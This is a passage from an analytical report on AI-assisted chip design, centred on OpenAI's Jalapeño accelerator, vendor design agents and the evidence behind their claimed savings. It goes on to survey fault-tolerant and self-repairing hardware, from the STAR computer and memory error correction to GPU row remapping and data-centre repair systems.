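| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| May 2026 | The first chips come back from the factory |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |

The nine months run from the first RTL to tape-out. Peddie, in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, counts about 16 months from the start of the programme to the same tape-out. The under-20-month period runs from the architecture to the first manufactured chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, also date the start of design work to mid-2024, nearly two years before the first chip.

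The June announcement overstates the speed when it describes nine months "from design to production". The factory had not returned a chip by the end of that period, and OpenAI was still qualifying the design for production in August.

Ho compares the nine months with an old norm of 18 months to two years, so OpenAI would have at least halved the usual time. He also gives reasons other than AI for the speed. The team avoided difficult new techniques such as stacking chips on top of one another or putting optical links in the package. He expects AI to make later projects faster than they would otherwise be, but would not promise to finish another in nine months.

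He told Tom's Hardware that the AI work began "back in November 2025" and that the models then improved enormously before tape-out, but the tape-out was also in November 2025. If the date were right, AI could have done almost nothing to shorten the nine months. He more likely misspoke, because Infobae places o3 at the start of the project, and o3 was an old model by November 2025. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing a record of which parts of the RTL came from a model, and when.

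### What the circuit gains measure

OpenAI's engineers also used models to improve the circuits that do arithmetic. Most of a language model's computing time goes to dot products, in which the chip multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results. For example, the dot product of (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) is 4 + 10 + 18 = 32. The chip computes billions of dot products for each answer, so it contains many copies of the same small circuits, and a saving in one is repeated across the chip.

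At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, OpenAI compared the improved circuits with versions that people had designed.

| Circuit | What it does | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 multiplier | Multiplies two 16-bit numbers | 56%, quantity not stated |
| FP4 dot-product block | Multiplies pairs of 4-bit numbers and adds the products | 21%, quantity not stated |
| FP32 accumulator | Keeps a running total in 32 bits | 10%, quantity not stated |
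| Matrix unit | Multiplies whole tables of numbers | 10% less area |
| SIMD unit | Applies one operation to many numbers at once | 8% less area |

ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the 56% as a gain in power, performance and area, without saying how OpenAI combined the three. If the figure refers to area alone, the new multiplier is less than half the size of the old one, but if it refers to power, delay and area multiplied together, a cut of only 24% in each would be enough, since 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76 is about 0.44.

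The two area figures are easier to interpret and probably matter more. A large percentage saving in one small circuit is a smaller percentage of the unit that contains it. If a multiplier took up 18% of a unit and became 56% smaller, the whole unit would become about 10% smaller. That saving can still be decisive late in a project, after the floorplan has fixed the size of each block. Tom's Hardware reports that the AI-assisted work let OpenAI fit circuitry into a block that would otherwise have been too small for it.

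These comparisons are better evidence than the nine-month figure because both versions of a circuit do the same job. Their weakness is that we don't know how much effort went into the human version. Engineers might have written it quickly and left the improvement to the models, or refined it for weeks. An engineer given the same extra attempts as the model might also have found some of the savings.

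Arithmetic circuits also suit AI unusually well, for the same reasons as the adders in PrefixRL. A formal tool can often prove that a new version is equivalent to the old one. The results provide little evidence about whether a model could have chosen Jalapeño's overall structure.

### Programming the finished chip

A new accelerator is of little use without kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as attention, which a language model uses to weigh earlier words when predicting the next one. Writing kernels for Jalapeño is harder than usual because the software has to control where each piece of data sits among the 64 cores. Engineers started with kernels that gave correct answers but ran slowly, and an AI system then rewrote them and tested the new versions on the chip.

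In one test on attention, the software went from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical maximum speed in about 40 hours, according to Infobae. Most of that 287-fold gain reflects how slow the first version was, so a comparison with kernels that experts had already written is fairer. On selected parts of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the experts' kernels. OpenAI cautions that these figures do not apply to the whole model.

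The team also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get three publicly available models that weren't in the original plan running well on Jalapeño within two months. This software work also affects hardware design, because if AI can write the kernels, architects can choose a design that people would have found too laborious to program.

### Jalapeño against Nvidia, and against its own revision

OpenAI tested Jalapeño with InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that measures how quickly and efficiently a system answers requests. In OpenAI's published results for three open models, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at its peak as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300. OpenAI also invited SemiAnalysis staff to its laboratory to inspect and benchmark the chip, so people outside the company have at least seen it run.

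The size of Jalapeño's lead depends on how Nvidia's chip, the GB300, is set up. On the model DeepSeek R1, the GB300 took 3.6 times as long as Jalapeño to respond. In another comparison, OpenAI ran the GB300 with multi-token prediction, in which a small model predicts several words ahead and the large one checks them together. ServeTheHome reports that Jalapeño's advantage then fell to 2.2 times in response time, and from 1.7 to 1.5 times in work per watt. Jalapeño did not use the technique in either test, so it may have room to improve.

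None of this measures how much AI helped with the design. OpenAI attributes the performance mainly to architectural decisions, such as keeping data close to the core that uses it, and people made those decisions. A team could have built the same architecture without AI, perhaps a year later, and gained nearly the same lead over Nvidia.

Jalapeño has also gone through a revision. Chip makers usually label the first version A0, and a change of letter, as in B0, normally means that the transistors have changed as well as the wiring. The B0 version reportedly delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than A0. Tom's Hardware considers this closer to the gain from a new generation than from a revision, and suggests that the first version may have contained oversights, without blaming either AI or the engineers. Some of the improvement could have been planned from the start. But if the team put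 off these improvements to tape out sooner, the nine-month project produced a less finished chip than a slower one might have.

### AMD, Google and Nvidia

OpenAI has since applied its models to designs from AMD, which has far more experience making processors. OpenAI published the results in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, the models rewrote the SystemVerilog code for circuits in AMD's next flagship graphics processor. The best improvement in power, performance and area was 14%, and gains on a new central processor were below 10%.

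AMD's baseline is probably harder to beat than Jalapeño's, because AMD's engineers have designed many generations of graphics processors and have a strong commercial reason to remove waste. But 14% is the highest result rather than the average, and both chips are still in development, so AMD may drop some of the changes. OpenAI also claims that the models did a year's conventional work in under five months, but the year is an estimate, since nobody carried out the same project conventionally.

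In a test from the same publication, OpenAI asked several models to make two small open-source RISC-V processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, do more work per second. A design scored zero if it didn't work or took up more than 16 times the original area. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, and the models did better when they redesigned a processor from its specification than when they edited the existing code. One likely reason is that editing preserves the old division into pipeline stages, which often limits the speed. But the area limit was very loose, since a production team would rarely accept a processor ten times as large for a moderate gain in speed.

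Google has used AI on its own chips for longer. It says AlphaChip has placed a growing share of the blocks in successive TPU generations. How AlphaChip compares with people and older programs remains in dispute. Its continued use is good evidence that Google's engineers find the layouts usable, but weaker evidence that the layouts are better than the alternatives, since a company may keep a tool because it saves staff time or because its own researchers built it.

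AlphaEvolve, the system behind ArchAgent, made a much smaller change to a TPU. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve, it edited the Verilog of an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices to remove unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google accepted the edit for an upcoming chip. The paper also reports that the synthesis tools had independently found the same saving, so the finished chip would apparently have been no larger without the edit. Still, the edit shows that an AI system can make a correct change to carefully optimised production code.

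In 2023, Nvidia's ChipNeMo project trained language models on the company's internal documents and code to answer engineers' questions, write scripts for design tools and summarise bug reports. Another Nvidia program, NVCell, redraws the library of standard cells when the company moves to a new manufacturing process. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2022 that the job had taken about ten people most of a year, and that NVCell could do most of the cells in a few days on a couple of graphics processors. People still drew the cells that the program could not complete. A cell library is only a small part of the work on a new chip.

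### The commercial agents

Most chip companies cannot build their own AI models, so they buy design software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens EDA. Synopsys introduced DSO.ai in March 2020. An engineer gives it targets for power, performance and area. It then runs the layout tools many times, using reinforcement learning to choose which settings to try next. Synopsys reported in early 2023 that customers had taped out 100 production chips with its help. By 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys adds generative AI for chip development with Synopsys.ai Copilot design software* put the number of chips designed with AI-enhanced tools at hundreds or even thousands.

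Those counts show that chipmakers routinely use this kind of AI. They do not measure how much it helps, because a chip is included whether DSO.ai laid out one block or fifty, and whether it cut power use by 1% or 20%.

Synopsys added a language-model assistant in November 2023. It first answered questions about the company's tools and later wrote scripts, RTL and assertions. An assertion is a statement that must hold at all times, such as "two units never receive permission to use the same wire in the same cycle". A formal tool then tries to prove it. In 2025, Synopsys said that 80% of the assertions its assistant wrote had correct syntax and 70% were functionally correct.

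An assertion that has valid syntax but describes the wrong behaviour is more dangerous than one with bad syntax, which the tool rejects and an engineer will correct. If both percentages refer to all the assertions, about one in eight of those the tool accepts describes the wrong behaviour. The proof of such an assertion may succeed and give false confidence, so an engineer still has to check every assertion against the specification.

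The agents announced in 2026 take on longer tasks. In September, Synopsys presented a platform called Autopilot and seven AgentEngineer agents, due late in the year, for jobs including verification, layout and analog design. Two days later it announced an agreement with OpenAI to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model trained to operate Synopsys's tools. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* reports that Cadence and Siemens are also promoting autonomous design agents.

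All of these systems depend on a loop much like Design Conductor's. Suppose a signal in a finished block arrives 40 picoseconds late. The agent reads the timing report and proposes a change, such as using larger gates on the slow path or moving some logic to the other side of a register. The established tools lay out the block again, recalculate the delays and check that the circuit still does the same thing. If the signal is still late, the agent tries another change. An engineer reviews the result before it goes into the full design.

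This arrangement lets a company use a model that is often wrong, because a failed proposal wastes only computing time. It works best for problems the tools can measure. No tool can detect that the specification describes the wrong feature, or that a list of tests leaves out an important case, which was the weakness DVBench exposed.

Synopsys has graded its agents on a scale borrowed from self-driving cars, where the top level, Level 5, is a system that makes decisions on its own. GPT-Synopsys, as the two companies describe it, would fall short of Level 5 because engineers would set the objectives and the agents would run the tools until the work was ready for review. Discussing Jalapeño, Ho told Xataka that OpenAI does not claim that anyone could build an advanced AI chip using Codex alone.

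### Comparing the claimed savings

The companies report savings in different units and against very different baselines. Every figure in the table below comes from the company that developed the AI.

| Task | Claimed result | Compared with | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño, first RTL to tape-out | 9 months | 18–24 months, a general estimate | OpenAI |
| Improving AMD's processors | Under 5 months | One year, an estimate | OpenAI |
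| Selected kernels for Jalapeño | 1.5–1.8 times as fast | Existing code by experts | OpenAI |
| Redrawing a cell library | A few days for most cells | About ten people for most of a year | Nvidia |
| Writing scripts for a timing tool | 10–20 times as fast | Writing by hand | Synopsys |
| Training junior engineers | 30% faster | Not stated | Synopsys |

The kernel result is the most reliable of these because both versions were timed on the same chip. Nvidia's figure compares a program with work the company had already done on earlier processes. The two claims about project length depend on someone's estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken.

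A large saving on one task may also have little effect on the whole project. If engineers spent 5% of their time writing scripts and AI made this 20 times as fast, the project would need only 4.75% less work. If AI halved the time spent on verification, which takes roughly half of a typical project, the saving would be 25%. The table has no separate figure for verification time, although a general speed-up would have to come from there.

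### Why one fast project cannot show what AI contributed

Nobody built Jalapeño without AI, so its nine months can only be compared with the schedules of other chip projects, which differed in many other ways. Several factors besides AI could each have saved months. Ho had previously worked on Google's TPUs, and Broadcom had helped other companies bring AI chips to manufacture. XLS can speed up design even when people write all the code. The team chose an architecture without 3D stacking. OpenAI had no customer to satisfy but itself, and according to ServeTheHome, it could keep changing the specification until the day the RTL was frozen.

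Companies also choose which projects to publicise. If ten companies tried AI-assisted design and only the fastest published its schedule, that schedule would look impressive even if AI had made no difference on average.

The records could also understate AI's effect. Jalapeño's engineers did most of the RTL work with much weaker models than were available a year later, and Ho says even his own team was surprised by how quickly Codex improved. A project that started in late 2026 might gain more.

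A chip company could measure the effect of AI agents at modest cost by randomly assigning half of a large chip's blocks to engineers with agents and the rest to engineers with ordinary tools. It would then compare hours worked, bugs found later, and final power and area. Both groups would have the same factory process, deadline and management. Engineers might share some knowledge across groups, and one chip might have too few blocks to detect a small effect, but the result would still be far more informative than comparing Jalapeño with an industry norm.

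### What surveys add

Surveys avoid one of these problems because they include projects that went badly. The best known is the Siemens verification study, which Wilson Research Group has conducted about every two years. Its rate of first-version success fell from 14.4% in 2024 to 5% in 2026. Given the size of the 2026 sample, the margin of error for that year runs from about 3% to 8%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Differences in who answered could still explain part of it.

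In the 2024 edition, engineers also reported that about three-quarters of custom-chip projects were behind schedule. Whether a project is late depends on its original plan. If a manager expects AI to halve the work and sets the deadline accordingly, the team may miss that deadline even if it finishes sooner than it would have without AI.

The share of chips whose first version was fit for production fell over the same two years in which AI tools spread quickly. Chips also became larger and more complicated in that time, and many companies with little experience began to design their own, so the timing doesn't show that AI caused the fall. But the fall is evidence against the claim that AI has already made chip design reliable across the industry. If AI had greatly improved verification on most projects, more first versions should have been fit for production, unless the added complexity cancelled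 out the gain.

Jalapeño's A0 chip ran real language models within weeks of coming back from the factory, which many engineers would call a success. Under the survey's definition, though, success depends on which version goes into OpenAI's data centres. If OpenAI deploys B0 because A0 was not good enough, even this unusually fast project would belong with the 95% that needed another attempt.

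## Experiments and field data on circuits that repair themselves

OpenAI could improve Jalapeño by producing a second version, but a chip already in service has to cope with new faults using the hardware it has. Radiation can flip a stored bit, and wires and transistors wear out. Engineers have known since the 1960s how to build computers that handle some of these faults without help, either by outvoting a faulty part or by switching to a spare. Neither method corrects a design error, because every copy of the part contains the same error and produces the same wrong answer.

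### Outvoting a faulty copy

Triple modular redundancy, the usual form of fault masking, takes a majority vote among three copies of a circuit. Suppose that each copy survives a mission with probability R, that the copies fail independently, and that the voting circuit never fails. All three copies survive with probability R³. Exactly two survive with probability 3R²(1 − R), since any one of the three could be the faulty one. The system works in both cases, so:

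R_system = R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

If R = 0.9, the system works with probability 2.43 − 1.458 = 0.972, which cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 2.8%. At R = 0.5 the system is exactly as reliable as a single copy, and below that it is less reliable. At R = 0.4 it works only 35% of the time, because faulty copies usually form the majority.

This makes voting a poor choice for long missions, since R falls as the parts age. If each copy fails at a constant rate λ, then R = e^(−λt), and integrating the formula over time gives an average life of 3/(2λ) − 2/(3λ) = 5/(6λ). That is 17% shorter than the 1/λ average for a single copy, although three copies are much less likely to fail early.

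Designers can do better by dividing the computer into sections and voting after each one. If a computer with R = 0.9 consists of ten equally reliable sections, tripling each section raises the reliability to about 0.997, because two faults now cause a failure only if they hit the same section. But this requires ten voters, which can also fail. Even in the simple arrangement, a voter that works less than 92.6% of the time would cancel out the benefit of the extra copies.

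### The STAR computer

Three units last much longer if two are switched off until needed. If switching is perfect and spares do not age while unpowered, the average life is 3/λ, or 3.6 times what voting achieves with the same parts. This gain depends on reliable switching. If each attempt to detect a fault and bring in a spare succeeds with probability c, the average life falls to (1 + c + c²)/λ, which is 2.71/λ for c = 0.9 but only 1.75/λ for c = 0.5.

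NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built an experimental computer on this principle for unmanned missions of ten years or more to the outer planets. It began operating in 1969. Avizienis, Gilley and colleagues (1971), in *The STAR (Self-Testing And Repairing) Computer*, describe it as a set of separate processors and memories, each with one or more unpowered spares.

STAR found many faults by checking every word that passed between its units. A number took up 28 bits, and four more bits held a check value that made the whole 32-bit word divisible by 15. For the number 100, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 15, the check value is 5. A single flipped bit changes the word by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 15, so the check always catches it. Some double errors get through, such as two flipped bits that turn 1 into 16, because both numbers leave a remainder of 1.

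This code still works after addition, so it could also expose a faulty adder. It does not work after logical operations such as AND, so STAR ran two logic processors and compared their results. Each unit also reported whether it was sending output and whether it had finished its task. A test-and-repair processor, called TARP, used the current instruction to work out what these reports should be, and treated any difference as a fault.

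When TARP detected a fault, it stopped the computer, reset every powered unit, and restarted the program from a saved point. If the fault was temporary, it did not recur and the program carried on. If the same unit failed again, TARP cut its power, switched on a spare, and returned to the saved point. All the units stayed connected to shared wires, but an unpowered unit sent only zeros, so TARP needed one power switch per unit rather than one for every wire.

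A fault in TARP, the small part of STAR that controlled reconfiguration, could have disabled the whole machine. STAR masked such faults by running three copies of TARP, which voted, and kept two more in reserve. If one copy disagreed with the other two, they tried to reset it to match them and replaced it if that failed. The designers kept TARP as simple as they could because the computer had to power three copies at all times.

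STAR was a working machine, built partly so that researchers could inject faults and watch it recover. Time's *A Star Is Born* reported that it did well in most test situations but could not have survived a burst of failures that came faster than it could switch in spares. Its expected lifetime is less certain because Avizienis and colleagues calculated it from failure rates for the computer on two 1969 Mars probes. A version designed for a proposed spacecraft was required to have a 95% chance of completing a mission of 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years.

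The embryonics project, which Daniel Mange and colleagues began in Lausanne in the 1990s, removed the central repair unit. They built circuits from identical cells, each of which stored the configuration of the entire circuit, much as a living cell carries a complete genome. Each cell used its row and column numbers to select its part of the configuration. If a cell failed its self-test, its whole column was bypassed. The columns beyond it then renumbered themselves, which shifted each column's functions over by one and brought a spare column at the edge into use. The design needed a great deal of extra memory, and the circuit still failed when the spare columns ran out.

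### Error correction and spare rows in memory

Both methods are now routine in memory chips. An error-correcting code stores extra bits that let the memory locate a wrong bit and flip it back. A textbook version protects four data bits with three check bits, which occupy positions 1, 2 and 4 of the seven. Each check covers the positions whose binary form includes the check's own number. If bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail while check 1 passes, and 2 + 4 gives the position of the error.

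Codes like this mask an error without repairing its cause, and they fail if too many bits go wrong together. *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (2024) reports that about 23% of the faults in one large system affected several bits, such as all or part of a row. One field study reviewed in *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) found that Chipkill, a stronger code that can correct the errors from an entire failed memory chip, reduced errors 42-fold compared with a code that corrects one bit.

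AI accelerators need strong error-correcting codes because they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips joined by vertical wires. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites fleet data in which HBM2 had roughly 500 times as many errors as DDR4, an ordinary server memory. Neither memory corrects errors inside the chip, so the figures reflect the raw devices, although the machines and workloads also differed. The newer HBM4 has seven bytes of protection for every 32 bytes of data, according to *Cerberus* (2026). Four of the seven let the memory correct up to 16 faulty bits by itself.

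Some faults exceed that limit or occur outside the area the code covers, as when a vertical wire breaks. If more bits are wrong than the code can handle, it may change bits that were right and leave an error too large for the computer's own code to fix.

A permanently damaged memory cell has to be replaced with a spare. Many chips contain a self-test circuit that finds bad cells by writing patterns into the memory and reading them back. The manufacturer then disconnects each faulty row or column and connects a spare, typically by cutting tiny fuses with a laser. According to *Architectural Techniques to Enable Reliable and Scalable Memory Systems* (2017), this works only while faults are rare, because one bad cell uses up a whole row of 10,000 to 100,000 bits and each fuse takes up as much space as tens of thousands of memory cells.

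Post-package repair does the same job after the chip is in its case, so a computer can replace a row that fails years later. It still replaces a whole row for each fault. *HARP* (2021) notes that repairing smaller sections wastes less memory but requires more changes to the circuits that carry the data.

Field records suggest that spares suit the faults that occur in practice. The same 2019 review cites a study in which permanent faults caused most memory errors, and they were often concentrated in a few machines. *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017) describes 14 months of records from Facebook's servers, in which 1% of the servers with correctable memory errors accounted for 97.8% of those errors. Replacing a few bad rows or modules could therefore remove most of the errors.

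### How well GPUs replace their own memory rows

Since 2020, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have been able to replace faulty memory rows with spares during service. Nvidia's *Row Remapping* says that every memory bank has its own spares and that a GPU can replace up to 512 rows. Each replacement is permanent and takes effect when the GPU next resets. On earlier models, software could only stop using a damaged region, up to 64 times. Linux can similarly retire faulty rows in the memory of AMD's MI300 accelerators, according to *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025).

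*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) measures how often remapping works. It analyses the error logs of Delta, a research system at the University of Illinois with two generations of Nvidia GPU.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Days of records | 895 | 146 |
| Memory per GPU | 40 GB | 96 GB |
| Double-bit errors | 1 | 17 |
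| Repeated single-bit errors at one address | 33 | 7 |
| Successful remappings | 34 | 16 |
| Failed remappings | 0 | 8 |

All the A100 remappings succeeded, while a third of the H100 remappings failed. However, all but one of the A100 remappings followed repeated single-bit errors, which the error-correcting code can normally fix. In those cases the GPU replaced a deteriorating row before it lost any data. Most of the H100 remappings followed double-bit errors, which the code can detect but not correct. The paper's text gives the H100 success rate as 59%, rather than the 67% calculated from these counts, possibly because it excludes remappings followed by a further error.

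The paper attributes the failures to a shortage of spares, since the H100 has 2.4 times as much memory as the A100 but the same limit of 512 rows. This is doubtful, because 24 faults across 608 GPUs could hardly have used up 512 rows on any of them. More likely, several faults hit the same bank and used up its few spares. All eight failures came early in the H100s' service, and two H100s with failed remappings had to be replaced, so a couple of defective GPUs may account for most of the failures.

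Even a successful remapping does not save the work in progress. After one double-bit error on an H100, the user's program failed, and the computer containing the GPU accepted no new work for 19 hours, until other programs had finished and the GPU could reset. In another case, the interruption lasted two minutes. When remapping fails, the GPU can often limit the damage by ending only the affected program and blocking off the faulty region of memory. Cui and colleagues found that, including these cases, the H100s handled 92% of the errors without becoming unusable.

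The H100s had one such error per GPU about every 88,800 hours, or ten years. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 would have one roughly every nine hours, and each could end a program running on thousands of GPUs. The records include only the faults that the GPUs detected, and some faults in large fleets give wrong results without triggering any check.

### Rewriting an FPGA damaged by radiation

In an FPGA, a flipped bit can change the circuit itself. The chip stores its logic as small tables in memory, and the table for a full adder's sum bit has eight entries, one for each combination of inputs. If radiation changes the last entry from 1 to 0, the adder calculates 1 + 1 + 1 as 2 and keeps making that mistake until something rewrites the entry.

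The standard remedy is scrubbing, in which a controller repeatedly reads the configuration memory and corrects any changed bits. Scrubbing works especially well with triple redundancy, because voting hides the error until the controller has removed it. Suppose that radiation has a 0.1% chance of damaging each copy of a circuit between one scrub and the next. Over 1,000 such periods, assuming a perfect voter and complete repairs, the chances that the system fails at some point are:

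| Arrangement | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One copy, no scrubbing | 63% |
| Three copies, no scrubbing | 69% |
| Three copies with scrubbing | 0.3% |

Without scrubbing, faults accumulate in the three copies, and the result is slightly worse than for a single copy. If the copies are scrubbed, the system fails only if two of them are damaged between one scrub and the next.

Scrubbing restores the circuit but not the data that passed through it, as *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) points out, so a wrong value may remain in a register. Permanent damage requires moving the logic to a healthy part of the chip. Early systems that did this needed an outside computer, often a PC, to generate the new configuration.

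*Emulated Integrity Replica* proposes a system that lets AI accelerators recover from faults without duplicating the circuit. It uses two digital models of the accelerator, a coarse one that detects when the hardware's behaviour has gone wrong and a more detailed one that reconstructs the correct state. *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) accepts this as a demonstration that an FPGA system can recover by itself, but notes that the system diagnoses only faults in the electrical platform. Detecting a faulty sensor that feeds the accelerator plausible but wrong readings would need a different kind of check.

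### Adjusting a circuit and reconnecting a wire

Analog circuits often deteriorate gradually instead of failing outright, so adjusting them can be more useful than switching to a spare. In 2013, engineers at Caltech reported a self-healing power amplifier for high-frequency radio signals. Sensors on the chip measured quantities such as temperature, current and output power, and a digital controller tried different settings of the amplifier's transistors until the output improved. When the engineers destroyed some of the transistors with a laser, the controller restored much of the performance in less than a second, without having to identify which transistors had failed.

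A material can also repair a broken conductor without a controller. Researchers at the University of Illinois covered a thin metal line with microscopic capsules of liquid gallium-indium alloy. When they bent the sample until the line cracked, the crack also broke the capsules, and the liquid metal flowed into the gap and restored the current almost immediately. Each capsule works only once. The test line was also simple and far wider than the wires in a modern processor, where leaking metal could connect wires that should be separate.

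All these methods depend on designers knowing what sort of fault to expect, such as a wrong bit, a dead row, a weak transistor or a crack, and supplying the check bits, spares, sensors or capsules to deal with it. Circuits produced by trial and error are a good test of whether self-repair always needs such foresight, because nobody has to specify how they should work.

### An evolved circuit that moved to new cells

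Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm to find a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) explains that the algorithm controlled 100 cells in one corner of a physical FPGA. Starting with 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits each, a PC loaded each one onto the chip, played the tones for five seconds, and measured how much the output differed between the two tones. The better configurations then supplied most of the material for the next generation, with some random changes.

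The task was difficult because the circuit had no clock and each cell responded in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeated every 0.1 or 1 millisecond. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit performed perfectly and needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, yet holding them at a constant value made the circuit worse. They probably acted through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, which a human designer would normally try to exclude.

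Relying on such effects made the circuit fragile. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but made occasional errors at 23.5 °C and 43 °C, temperatures at which ordinary digital chips work normally. Thompson expected that it might fail on another chip of the same type. He did not test this in the experiment, but he did load the final generation of circuits into a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7% there. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and after 100 more generations the algorithm had restored perfect performance.

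This method of repair works better than the fall of 7% suggests. If the original corner of the chip had burned out, the PC could have tested the 50 stored configurations in the new region in about four minutes and found one that was nearly perfect. Full recovery would have taken about seven hours, and neither step would have required anyone to predict how the new cells differed from the old ones.

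The algorithm still needed a working PC, test tones with known answers, and thousands of unused cells on the chip. Those cells were healthy, whereas real damage might leave scattered faults. So evolution removes the need to predict the particular fault, but it still requires spare material and a way to measure success. Measuring success is much harder for a processor than for a tone detector, since five seconds of testing would not show that every instruction works. Thompson's plan for a more robust circuit also required people to anticipate some operating conditions, because he proposed evolving it on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

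### Learned repair

In *Self-Organising Digital Circuits*, Barylli, Béna and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network in advance to repair simulated circuits with a few hundred gates, which avoids starting a new search after every fault. They criticise conventional fault tolerance for relying on "anticipation". Each gate is a table of 16 entries, as in an FPGA. The same small network runs at every gate and exchanges information only with the gates wired to it. At each step it adjusts the tables slightly, and the changes spread through the circuit without a central controller.

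The network trained on reversible damage in circuits with 40 gates corrupted at once, about 17% of the total. It restored more than 99.99% of output bits in a binary adder even when the damage was up to five times as large. It usually found different tables that gave the same answers rather than recreating the originals. But scrubbing from a stored copy would restore the circuit exactly after this kind of fault, so the network would be useful mainly where no trustworthy copy existed.

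Permanent damage is a harder test because the network has to route the calculation around dead gates. After the researchers disabled 10% of a circuit's gates, the network restored the circuit's accuracy on individual bits to about 97%. If errors in the 12 output bits were independent, only about 69% of complete answers would be right, far too few for a processor.

The network repaired patterns and amounts of damage that were not in its training, which contradicts the strict claim that designers must anticipate every fault. But it handled permanent faults much better when its training had included them, so the researchers still had to choose which kinds of fault to prepare for. The network also learned during training what the circuit should calculate. When the wiring varied from one circuit to the next, the network needed an error signal at each output, and it still could not learn exact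 arithmetic.

Production FPGAs contain thousands to millions of these tables, and Barylli and colleagues describe their work as a proof of principle. According to a survey cited in *From Sensors to Silicon*, a complete self-healing system needs health sensors, diagnosis, a way to choose a response, and hardware it can reconfigure, and fully autonomous versions are immature.

Learned repair also leaves the repair system itself exposed to faults, a problem that STAR's designers solved by triplicating TARP. In the simulations, faults affected the circuit's gates but not the network that repaired them. On a real chip, the network would need its own hardware, and it keeps 64 numbers in memory for each gate to maintain a 16-bit table. If that hardware sat beside the gates, most faults would probably hit the repair system instead of the circuit. A separate processor could run the network, as the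 PC did for Thompson, but that processor would also need protection from faults.

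## Fault records and robot trials in data centres

Chips cannot repair some faults with their own spares, such as those in two of Delta's H100 GPUs. In a large data centre, software detects most hardware faults, moves the work to another machine and requests the repair. A technician still fits the new part in nearly all cases, although Microsoft, Meta and others are testing robots for some of this work.

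### From broken part to working machine

Engineers at Facebook illustrate the company's repair system, FBAR (Facebook auto-remediation), with a web server whose disk has broken. FBAR confirms that the hardware is damaged and classifies the fault as a disk failure. It then takes the server out of service and flags it for a new part. A technician replaces the disk and marks the server as repaired, and FBAR takes control of it again. Much the same steps follow when a GPU fails during a training run.

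| Step | Broken disk in a web server | Failed GPU in a training run | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A health check finds disk errors | The job crashes or stalls | Software |
| Diagnosis | FBAR identifies the disk | A program searches the logs for the faulty server | Software, with engineers on hard cases |
| Removal | The server stops receiving traffic | The server leaves the training pool | Software |
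| Restart | Other servers handle the traffic | The job resumes on a spare server | Software |
| Repair request | Ticket for a new disk | Ticket for a new GPU or server | Software |
| Exchange | New disk | New GPU or server | Technician |
| Retest | Checks before return to service | Checks before return to the pool | Software |

After the restart, users have their service back, but the server stays broken, possibly for days, until the exchange repairs it.

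FBAR began in 2011 as a set of scripts for small, repetitive faults that engineers had been fixing by hand. Meta (2021), Facebook's parent company, describes a much larger system. A program called MachineChecker regularly examines every machine for problems such as disk errors or a slow network connection. Another, MindTheGap, finds machines that have not reported recently and forces a check on them. FBAR tries software remedies first. If they fail and the hardware looks faulty, RepairBrain chooses a more drastic action, such as reinstalling the machine's software. It either follows rules that engineers have written or uses a machine-learning model to predict which action is most likely to work. If the action is to swap a memory module or a processor, RepairBrain creates a ticket for a technician.

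New hardware can fail in ways that no existing rule covers, which is one reason Facebook (2020) gives for using machine learning to predict repairs. Some faults are temporary and appear mostly under heavy load, according to *Hardware remediation at scale*, so a server can fail in use and then pass a test when idle.

Facebook (2021) claims that FBAR makes isolated failures "a nonissue". That is fair for people using the website, but technicians still have to deal with the tickets. Meta's 2021 account does not give the number of tickets or how often RepairBrain chooses the wrong action.

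### Interruptions in large training runs

The failure of one web server hardly affects the others, but in a large training run thousands of GPUs usually work in step, so one failure can stop them all. Engineers limit the lost work by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which training can resume.

The team that trained K2, a language model with 65 billion parameters, used 60 servers with 480 GPUs and kept four servers in reserve. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), hardware problems occurred almost every week. When a server failed, the team replaced it with a spare and restarted training from the latest checkpoint. Smaller projects may have less automation. For the Salamandra models, somebody had to submit a new job by hand after every interruption, although *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that the scheduling software could have queued follow-on jobs in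 advance.

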